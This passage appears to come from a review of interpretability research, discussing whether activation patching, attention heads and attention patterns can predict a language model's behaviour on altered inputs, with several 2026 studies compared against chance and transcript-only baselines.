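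A method based on activation patching did best in 8 of 10 tests with altered inputs. It copied the causal state from a new question into familiar questions and checked whether the model's answer carried over. If the answer carried over, the model had probably used its normal procedure on the new question and answered correctly.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The heads in the question-forming networks are a partial counterexample, because they predicted the rule fairly well even though flattening them made almost no difference. But they predicted a general tendency across networks, which is easier than predicting a single answer.

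Results from larger models are mixed. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention patterns can predict whether a language model has completed code correctly. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a contest to predict whether a model that solves a mathematical problem will also solve altered versions of it. They cite the bracket study as a precedent. In their preliminary tests, a predictor based on internal states was right 58% of the time and one based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

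Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave AI agents tools for reading a language model's internal activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. The agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The tools were not attention heat maps, but predictions from attention weights should be compared with the same baseline, because beating chance doesn't show that the weights help if someone could make the same prediction without looking inside the model.
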